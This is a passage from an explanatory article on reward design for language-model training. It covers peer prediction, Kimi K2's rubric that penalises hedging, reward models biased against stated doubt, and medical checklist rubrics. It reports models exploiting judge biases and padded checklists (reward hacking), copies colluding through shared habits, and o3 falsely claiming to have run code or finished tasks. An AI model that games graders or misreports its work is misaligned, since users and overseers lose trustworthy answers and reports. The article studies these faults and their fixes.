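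*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) stabilized training by excluding wrong majority answers, which requires knowing which ones are wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on rephrased questions, and its accuracy held up where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. In theory, though, a model can still earn the maximum reward by answering "0" to every version of every question.

### Truthfulness when the other party is truthful

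Researchers in economics and computer science faced a similar problem with product reviews and survey answers that nobody could check. Their solution, peer prediction, pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Honesty is then typically an equilibrium, meaning that it is a best choice for each person as long as the others are honest too.

Rewarding agreement alone doesn't ensure honest reporting. Suppose two reviewers separately test whether a product works. Each gets a "yes" signal 80% of the time, but when one gets a "no" signal, the other gets "yes" 60% of the time. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a "no" signal has a 60% chance of agreement by falsely reporting "yes" and only a 40% chance by honestly reporting "no".

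In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed using each report to forecast the other reviewer's report, and scoring that forecast with a proper rule. Here, a "no" report becomes a 60% forecast that the other reviewer will report "yes", and a "yes" report becomes an 85% forecast. Under the Brier score, falsely reporting "yes" lowers the expected reward by (0.85 − 0.60)² = 0.0625. The designer has to know these percentages in advance. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate them for written reviews.

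In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to avoid this requirement by subtracting the agreement expected across unrelated questions. In a simple version, a reviewer earns 1 point for matching the other reviewer's report on the same product and loses 1 point for matching the other reviewer's report on a different product.

| Report after a "no" signal | Agreement alone | Agreement minus agreement on an unrelated question |
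|---|---|---|
| "No" (honest) | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 |
| "Yes" (false) | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

After a "yes" signal, a reviewer earns 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05 for reporting honestly and −0.05 for falsely reporting "no". Honesty is now the best choice after either signal, as long as the other reviewer is honest.

The subtraction also removes the reward for fixed answers:

| What both reviewers do | Agreement alone | With the subtraction |
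|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Always report "yes" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite | 0.76 | 0.08 |

A reward for agreement alone is highest when both reviewers always report "yes", the same flaw as in majority reward. With the subtraction, honest reporting earns a higher reward than a fixed answer but no more than reversing every answer. If the other reviewer always reports "yes", every report earns 0, so honesty has no advantage. In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to more than two possible answers by rewarding pairs of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance.

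Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, needs only one question. Each person answers it and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The scheme scores the predictions and also rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% say "no" when the typical prediction was 20%, a "no" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and a "yes" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect. In a large group with shared background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium.

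### Peer payments for language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models using the determinant of a table of their joint answers. The two honest reviewers both report "yes" 68% of the time and both report "no" 8% of the time, and each kind of disagreement occurs 12% of the time. The determinant is 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If one reviewer always reports "yes", the determinant is 0. The reward depends on the square of the determinant, so once again, reversing every answer earns as much as honesty.

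Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, which they call the expert, to measure how much one answer helps predict another. The payment for an answer is

ln(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − ln(probability of the other answer before)

If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 20% to 40%, the first answer earns a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged earns 0. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward.

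To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

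The experiment is evidence that the reward can detect deceptive answers when they are a minority. It is a weaker test of the equilibrium, because three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive and the training used a fixed set of scored answers. It doesn't show whether models would stay honest if they trained together and each model's reward depended on the others' changing answers.

### When the peers are copies

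The main objection to using copies of one model as peers is that they share errors. Peer prediction generally assumes that the parties' reports are related only through the facts being reported. Copies of a model have the same training and therefore many of the same misconceptions and habits. In one study, He and colleagues selected problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong and more than 40% of its 64 attempts gave that answer. Independent mistakes would rarely coincide so often on problems with many possible answers.

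The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not for a habit that makes the answer vary with the question. Suppose two copies ignore the facts and report "yes" when a question is worded positively, which is half the time, and "no" otherwise. They always agree on the same question and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.08 for the honest reviewers in the earlier example. If one copy starts reporting the facts, and these are unrelated to the wording, its payment falls to 0. The determinant also favors the copies, at 0.25 compared with 0.04 for the honest reviewers.

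Ding found a similar problem when trying to prevent collapse under majority reward. A bonus for spreading answers evenly across a batch stopped the small transformer from giving the same answer to every input. But training then reinforced another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell.

Peer prediction aims to elicit what a model believes, which may be wrong. If most copies of the model believe a false answer, the reward can be higher for that answer than for a better-informed copy's correction, even when every copy reports honestly.

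One reply is to use a large and varied group of models. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, even if the models have different background beliefs, and they found that larger groups detected deception better. But the proof assumes that the models' beliefs are independent draws from one population. It also requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying, if there are four possible answers and both of the proof's measures of variation are 1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Qiu and colleagues also say their theorems don't cover collusion, in which several models coordinate their lies.

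Another reply is that shared errors matter less if the copies share enough correct information. Wilson and colleagues' results support this for majority reward, since training still improved a model when its wrong answers had no common direction. A developer can check for harmful patterns with a small answer key. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO for this purpose, and accuracy on it peaked close to where accuracy peaked on their other tests.

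## Kimi K2's rubric and the price of expressing doubt

When a model judges its own open-ended answers, developers often give it a rubric to judge them by. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025, graded some of its own answers this way during training. Its developers acknowledged that their rubric may favour answers that sound confident over answers that admit doubt.

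### Kimi K2 as its own critic

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a reward method for tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The model writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs to rank them. A core rubric describes good answers in general, and a prescriptive rubric aims to stop the model from raising its reward with tricks that don't improve the answer. Staff also write criteria for particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh all of these against its own judgment, so the written rules don't fully determine the reward. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, which should tie its judgments more closely to correctness.

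In an appendix, Kimi Team warns that the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and that the rubric rewards decisive answers when users ask for a recommendation or an explanation. The model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. The appendix gives no measurement of this effect, so it is only a prediction from the rules.

The rubric explicitly favors decisive answers, calling for "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. But the appendix lists only two prescriptive rules, and neither mentions hedging. One bans opening compliments, and the other bans any sentence that explains why the response is good. Perhaps the full rubric had more rules, or the critic also applied the ban on self-praise to expressions of doubt.

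Banning self-praise makes sense. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward model that compares pairs of answers against a rubric. The model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 1 of 541 test answers before training and 56 after, while the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. A rule against such claims removes the reward for a false report, but a rule against "I might be wrong" penalizes a report that may well be true.

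### The paired-answer test

A developer can check how a rubric treats doubt before training. The test takes an answer, adds a true statement of doubt to a copy, and compares the two rewards, using right and wrong answers separately. If the statement changes the reward by x when the answer is right and by y when it is wrong, then at belief p it changes the expected reward by

px + (1 − p)y

Suppose a criterion deducts 0.1 for any hedge. Then x and y are both −0.1, and so is the expected change, whatever the model believes. Hiding doubt therefore always scores higher than expressing it, and a model that is 5% sure loses as much by expressing doubt as one that is 95% sure.

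A criterion tied to correctness could instead deduct 0.1 for doubt about a right answer and add 0.1 for doubt about a wrong one. Expressing doubt then raises the expected reward only when the model is less than 50% sure of its answer. In general, this threshold is the credit divided by the sum of the credit and the deduction, so a credit four times as large as the deduction raises it to 80%.

| Belief that the answer is right | Deduct 0.1 for any doubt | Deduct 0.1 if right, add 0.1 if wrong | Deduct 0.1 if right, add 0.4 if wrong |
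|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 70% | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The credit can create an incentive to fail on purpose. If the rubric gives no separate reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with a hedge is guaranteed 0.4 under the last formula, more than any honest attempt earns. Adding a full point for a right answer removes this incentive, because a right answer with a hedge then earns 0.9.

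Tying the credit to correctness also requires knowing which answers are right, and Kimi K2's rubric covers tasks where often nobody knows this. But even an open-ended answer contains individual claims that a judge can check. For other parts of Kimi K2's training, Moonshot built a judge that finds factual claims that the material given to the model doesn't support. A similar judge could decide whether a particular claim should be hedged.

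Ranking can magnify a slight bias against hedging, much as GRPO's division magnifies a tiny bonus. If Kimi K2 writes eight equally good answers and one of them contains a hedge, a critic that penalizes hedging only to break ties will still rank that answer last.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

A reward model trained on human preferences can penalize doubt even without a written rule against it. In 2024, Leng and colleagues ran a version of the paired-answer test by comparing high- and low-confidence copies of answers. They also attached a high confidence score to the worse of two responses and a low one to the better. The reward models then rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

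To see what this does in training, they trained Llama 3 8B with and without prompts that asked for a confidence score. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on three of their six test sets when the model answered without written reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| RLHF, no requests for confidence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
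| RLHF with requests, original reward model | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| RLHF with requests, retrained reward model | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| RLHF with requests, adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Without the requests, RLHF lowered the error on four of the six sets, but with them it raised the error on five. This fits the bias in the reward model, since training can reinforce an inflated confidence score only if the model writes one.

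The retrained reward model had learned to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The adjusted reward needs no retraining. It removes the confidence statement, gets the reward model's score r for the rest of the answer, and compares r with a running average m. If the model stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

This formula passes the paired-answer test if "right" means "scores above average", because expressing doubt lowers the reward for above-average answers and raises it for the rest. But the reward is a straight-line function of s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, as under the linear rule. At s = 0 the reward is m, however bad the answer is, so when the model predicts a below-average score, it has no incentive to improve its answer unless it can raise the score above average. The lower calibration errors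 show that a formula with these faults can still improve on a biased reward model.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including four at or near the state of the art. They compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On average, the models chose a right answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer included the hedge.

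The table gives results for two of the models. Skywork's model led a major leaderboard for reward models at the time.

| Question set | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, Skywork | Same, AllenAI | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer, Skywork | Same, AllenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 0.7% | 5.6% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 2.4% | 28.3% | 46.3% | 56.8% |
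| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 8.3% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 77.7% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 10.0% | 8.5% | 43.0% | 38.6% |

On school math, the Skywork model almost never preferred the hedged copy of a wrong answer. When it could tell the right answer from the wrong one, it also preferred the plain copy of the right answer every time. Hiding doubt was therefore close to a dominant strategy. AllenAI's model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it usually preferred hedged wrong answers and plain right ones. These percentages measure how often each copy won, not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate how unsure a model would have to be before expressing doubt earned more reward.

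Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining. They found the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, and removed that component from the activations before the model scored an answer. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell to less than two percentage points in every model, and in two models it became a small bonus. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train language models with the corrected scores, so the effect on a trained model's honesty is unknown.

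*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the language models it tested as judges were biased against expressions of uncertainty, even though these didn't affect whether an answer was correct. Kimi K2's critic is also a language model, so it might penalize doubt even if no rule in its rubric required it.

### When hedging earns too much

A judge can also give hedging too much credit. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) asked models to predict how historical autobiographers would respond to events in their lives. Language models graded the predictions from 1 to 5, with 1 for a refusal or an answer that missed the point. An audit found that the judges sometimes gave refusals a 2 or 3, especially refusals that included related facts.

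When the models had no background material on the author, longer answers also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60. Gulaya attributes this to padding with hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify. The correlation nearly disappeared when the models had background material. In a separate check, padding a correct answer never raised its score and sometimes lowered it, so the judges didn't simply prefer length. The rubric was for evaluation, but if it were used in training, the same leniency would reward a model for hedging everything.

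*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tries to prevent this when training image-captioning models. It counts words such as "possibly" and "appears" and sets a limit that rises with the caption's length. Each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by about 39%.

Beyond the limit, a positive reward shrinks by the same proportion whether or not the doubt is justified, so the model earns more by hiding further doubt unless the judge gives hedged errors enough extra credit. Hedges within the limit carry no penalty, so if the judge treats a hedged error more leniently than a plain one, the model does best by using them on the claims it doubts most. The limit would then lead the model to place its hedges better as well as use fewer of them. The model could also evade the limit by expressing doubt in words that aren't on the list.

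### Rubricon's filter

Another response is to remove criteria that reward hedging. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write and refine rubrics for tasks without answer keys. In the last stage, a language model flags criteria that a weak or evasive answer could pass. These include criteria that reward "epistemic hedging", such as "I don't know" or "data unavailable", over making reasonable assumptions and finishing the analysis.

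The instructions give "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as an example of a bad criterion. They suggest instead requiring the answer to state the assumed value and use it consistently in the calculation. "Does not fabricate data" is also a bad criterion under the instructions, because an answer that says nothing passes. The filter exempts necessary safety criteria and cases where only a prohibition makes sense.

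The objection to evasive answers is sound, but the suggested replacement criterion has a different weakness. Suppose a user asks for a company's value without giving a growth rate. The table compares three possible answers under the original criterion, the replacement and a combination of the two.

| Answer | Labels assumptions | States and applies the value | Labels the value as assumed and applies it |
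|---|---|---|---|
| Says the data is unavailable and stops | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Assumes 5%, says so, finishes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Presents 5% as a fact, finishes | Fail | Probably pass | Fail |

Only the combined criterion rejects both the evasive answer and the misleading one. Rubricon's guidelines discourage combining requirements but allow it when neither is useful without the other.

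The pipeline removes flagged criteria instead of using the replacements the filter proposes. Without the original criterion, an answer earns the same reward whether or not it labels the 5% as an assumption, so the model loses an incentive to be honest. But if the judge is even slightly biased against doubt, the completed answer without the label will earn more than the one with it. The judge also sees only the response and one criterion at a time, so it can't check whether the user supplied the 5%.

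Tkachenko and colleagues guard against invented facts at an earlier stage, when the pipeline turns a flaw in a sample answer into a new criterion. Its instructions are to drop any criterion that demands details with no available source, or reword it so that the correct behaviour passes, because such a criterion would "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap". A reworded criterion might accept either the requested figure or a statement that it is unavailable. The later filter could then flag that criterion for rewarding hedging, so the two instructions may conflict.

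Removing flagged criteria and criteria that weaker models passed more often than stronger ones slightly raised the average correlation between the rubrics' rankings of answers and those from expert-written rubrics, from 0.395 to 0.408. A model trained with the finished rubrics also scored 4.5% higher on medical questions than one trained with the best competing automatic rubrics. Neither result shows the effect of the hedging filter alone or measures its effect on honesty.

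When a rubric stops rewarding doubt, users lose more if models had expressed that doubt mainly in their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most errors came without a warning. Using the presence and strength of hedging to tell right answers from wrong ones gave a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Better-placed hedges can be much more useful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when none had a hedge. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong ones, acceptance fell to 34%, with no significant change for the right ones. They also tried placing hedges using a measure of the AI's own uncertainty, but it missed some errors, and people accepted 62% of those, compared with 56% when there were no hedges.

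## Medical checklists that pay for naming a step

A rubric can reward a model for looking thorough even if none of its criteria concern doubt. Medical rubrics, for example, often list dozens of things an answer should contain, most of which are much easier to mention than to reason about.

### A fixed reward for each criterion

In the usual design, the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns:

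reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind as the basic form of a rubric reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from a medical training set. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, including these four:

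| Criterion | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | 4.3% |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | 3.9% |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | 3.4% |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 7 | 3.0% |

Repeating what the user said about the accident earns almost as much as listing the warning signs. Adding a line about whiplash brings the total to 6.4%, so these two easy statements together earn more than the list of warning signs, even though only the list could get the user to a hospital.

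If pᵢ is the model's chance of meeting criterion i, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Raising any pᵢ by one percentage point therefore adds a fixed amount, however hard that is to do, and the effort test checks for this weakness. Suppose two criteria are each worth 0.04. A stock phrase raises the chance of meeting one of them from 20% to 95%, while careful reasoning raises the chance of meeting the other from 20% to 30%. The phrase adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.004 for the reasoning.

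### Editing answers before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive without training a model. It took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
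| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The paraphrase changes nothing important, so it gives a baseline for how much the reward varies. Naming an item raises the reward by far more than that. Deleting the most important recommendation lowers the reward by less than one point, so an answer that drops it and names one more item should gain about 6 points if the effects are additive. Adding the needless test doesn't lower the reward because no criterion penalizes it.

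### What training produced

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on this kind of reward with GRPO and evaluated it on HealthBench with two scores. *Coverage* is the score on each question's checklist, which resembles the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

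Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked. In repeat runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One criterion is that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

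The appropriateness scores came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from clinicians. On a set of answers that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on criteria about complex responses. Appropriateness also fell when two other models scored it, but by different amounts, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. The score fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge.

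Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the maximum response length shortened answers by 42%, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalizing needless tests together left appropriateness at 25.3. The training questions didn't cause the fall either, since a model that learned to imitate high-scoring answers from the same rubric dataset reached 66.3.

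### Counting criteria only together

The paper's fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five "dimensions". An answer earns a dimension's full weight if it meets every criterion in that dimension, and nothing otherwise. For the car accident, the four dimensions are recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely tests and communicating clearly.

Each dimension also has a failure clause, which describes an error that fails the dimension regardless of what else the answer contains. For example, the emergency dimension fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A language model writes the dimensions and clauses before training, and the judge then gives one verdict per dimension.

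The formula changes what an isolated mention is worth. If dimension k has weight Wₖ and the model meets its criteria independently, the expected reward for raising pᵢ increases at the rate

(Wₖ / total weight) × (product of the chances of meeting the dimension's other criteria)

In a dimension with four criteria and 59 of the 233 points, meeting a criterion with a weight of 10 always adds 0.043 under the ordinary sum. Under ProRubric, most of the reward comes from meeting all of a dimension's criteria, so meeting that same criterion adds 0.03 on average if the model meets each of the other three half the time, and 0.22 if it meets each of them 95% of the time.

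In the edit test, ProRubric cut the gain from naming an item to 2.2 points, and the needless test now lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2, possibly because many answers had already failed the dimension and could not lose more points on it.

| Training reward, same medical questions | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
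| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered over a third of the loss but remained well below the untrained model. It still sums rewards across dimensions, so extra material can raise the total, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, versus 3,000 for the untrained model. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score did about as well, so how the criteria are grouped may matter less than avoiding a separate reward for each one.

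Merging everything into one dimension gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. In about two thirds of the groups GRPO used for comparison, all the answers then earned the same reward, so those groups gave the model nothing to learn from.

The last two rows add a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The physician criteria measure something similar, so part of the improvement comes from training on what the test measures.

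### How well the edit test predicts training

The researchers repeated the analysis in three other domains, using four general criteria for appropriateness. They also tested a second edit, which added correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
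| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the strongest incentives and the largest fall in appropriateness, but the other domains didn't follow this pattern. In science, naming an item earned nothing because the criteria often require a full derivation, yet appropriateness fell more than in dialogue. Writing improved even though its reward for unrequested material was slightly higher than dialogue's. The paper doesn't explain why. So the test shows what a reward encourages, but whether that harms the answers depends on the task.

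### Judge error and rubric design

A model can earn credit it doesn't deserve because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, separates these causes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated how much of the weight of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met belonged to criteria that all three models on a separate panel rejected.

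Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine. The true error rates may be higher, since one favourable panel vote was enough to clear a mark.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited marks by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as fewer items than the criterion asked for. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, with a similar mix of causes. Accepting part of a requirement is a particular risk for ProRubric, because a judge that overlooks one missing part can give credit for a whole dimension.

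*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. Both judges still gave credit most of the time, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%.

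A stronger judge doesn't fix the rubric, however. After a model was trained with the stronger judge in medicine, graders using the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, graders from the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

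The rubrics' contents may explain why. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. This is a correlation from one training run per set-up. The graders were also models, although the panel's marks agreed fairly well with experts' marks on a separate set of answers.

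Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames how the marks are combined. Its own results support both explanations. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, changing how the marks are combined raised it by 10.8, and doing both raised it by 17.1.

### Making needless text cost something

Another repair is to reward concise, correct answers as well as complete ones. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split an answer into units of about one sentence. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and recall R is the ordinary rubric score. If both matter equally, the reward is

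2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, all useful, and meets 60% of the rubric, so its ordinary reward is 0.60. Adding five needless sentences raises that reward to 0.65, but it lowers precision from 1 to 0.67 and the combined reward from 0.75 to 0.66.

In a blind comparison of overall quality, a model trained on the ordinary reward beat the untrained model on only 10.6% of medical test questions. Adding precision to the reward raised the win rate to 68.0% on those questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. Unlike ProRubric, this change left the trained model ahead of the original, but the studies used different models and measures, so the results aren't directly comparable. The method also relies on a judge to classify sentences as necessary or unnecessary, and the candidate judges that Ryu and colleagues tested agreed only moderately with stronger models on those classifications.

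Deducting points for mistakes has a similar effect. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a model that lost points for incorrect content earned a lower training reward than one graded only on whether it met each checklist item. The first model scored higher on medical tests, 51.51 against 49.26, and gave shorter answers.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step. In their ordinary medical run, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. But the reward still favors answers that merely name a step, because before GRPO's normalization, random omission only shrinks each answer's average advantage by the same factor. Yang and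 colleagues suggest that the added randomness makes the model slower to learn tricks that depend on a single criterion.

### A deliberately planted fault

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore presents CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers add one known bias to an otherwise ordinary score:

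reward = judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the chosen feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, blessing phrases, a particular format and self-praise. Under the reward formula, adding the feature raises the reward unless it lowers the judge's ordinary score by more than 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical questions and on instruction following, for eight combinations.

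The model exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessing phrases in medical answers, but not until step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. In the other two cases it never began, perhaps because the model rarely produced the feature by chance.

The way self-praise and the favoured words correlated with answer quality early in training may explain some of the delay. In the first 60 steps of instruction following, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 116.

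The damage could be large. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training it without the added bias raised that score to 47.4, while training it with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

### What a paper check can find

A developer can find some of these faults by reading the reward, but others require testing the judge.

| Fault | Where to look before training |
|---|---|
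| Easy and difficult criteria earn fixed amounts | The formula |
| Needless text or tests cost nothing | The list of criteria |
| Naming an item earns credit without analysis | The criterion's wording, then edited answers |
| Credit remains after the required content is gone | Answers with that content deleted |
| The judge favours self-praise or certain words | Pairs of answers that differ only in that feature |

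Replacing the judge can reduce the last three faults but not the first two. The third can come from either the criterion or the judge. If the criterion is "mentions internal bleeding", a judge that credits a bare mention is applying it correctly. If the criterion is "explains why internal bleeding is possible", crediting a bare mention is a judging error.

### Looking thorough and claiming work

An answer to the accident victim could list whiplash, internal bleeding and a spinal injury without containing a false sentence. A reader may assume that the model weighed each possibility, even though the answer doesn't include that claim. If the model writes "I checked your symptoms against the emergency guidelines" without doing so, it makes a false claim about its work, which an evaluator can detect from a log of its actions. The list contains no such claim to check, so the evaluator has to judge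 whether the answer includes any real analysis.

The edit test measured the reward for lists of this kind, not for false claims. In a case from Fan and Yoon, the model gave no such list and made no false claim, but the judge made a false report. A patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The judge marked this criterion as met, although the model had said only that guidelines vary by region.

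Fixing one problem can make the other worse. ProRubric lowers the reward for an isolated mention but raises it for whatever completes a dimension. In the earlier example, a false claim that the judge accepts as the last missing item would earn 0.25, compared with 0.043 under the ordinary sum. A precision score might not penalize the claim either, because it could look relevant and plausible.

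## Paying for confessions separately from the task

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had said it ran code when it hadn't. OpenAI also wrote in the system card for GPT-5, a safety document published with that model, that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, or invented past experiences.

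The card suggests that some deception may come from pretraining text. It also says that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This explanation is an inference, since the card reports no experiment that varied o3's reward.

### Rewarding the admission that a task is impossible

To reduce such claims, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some browsing tools returned only error codes, and some questions were about an image that the developers had removed. The table shows how often each model's responses were deceptive.

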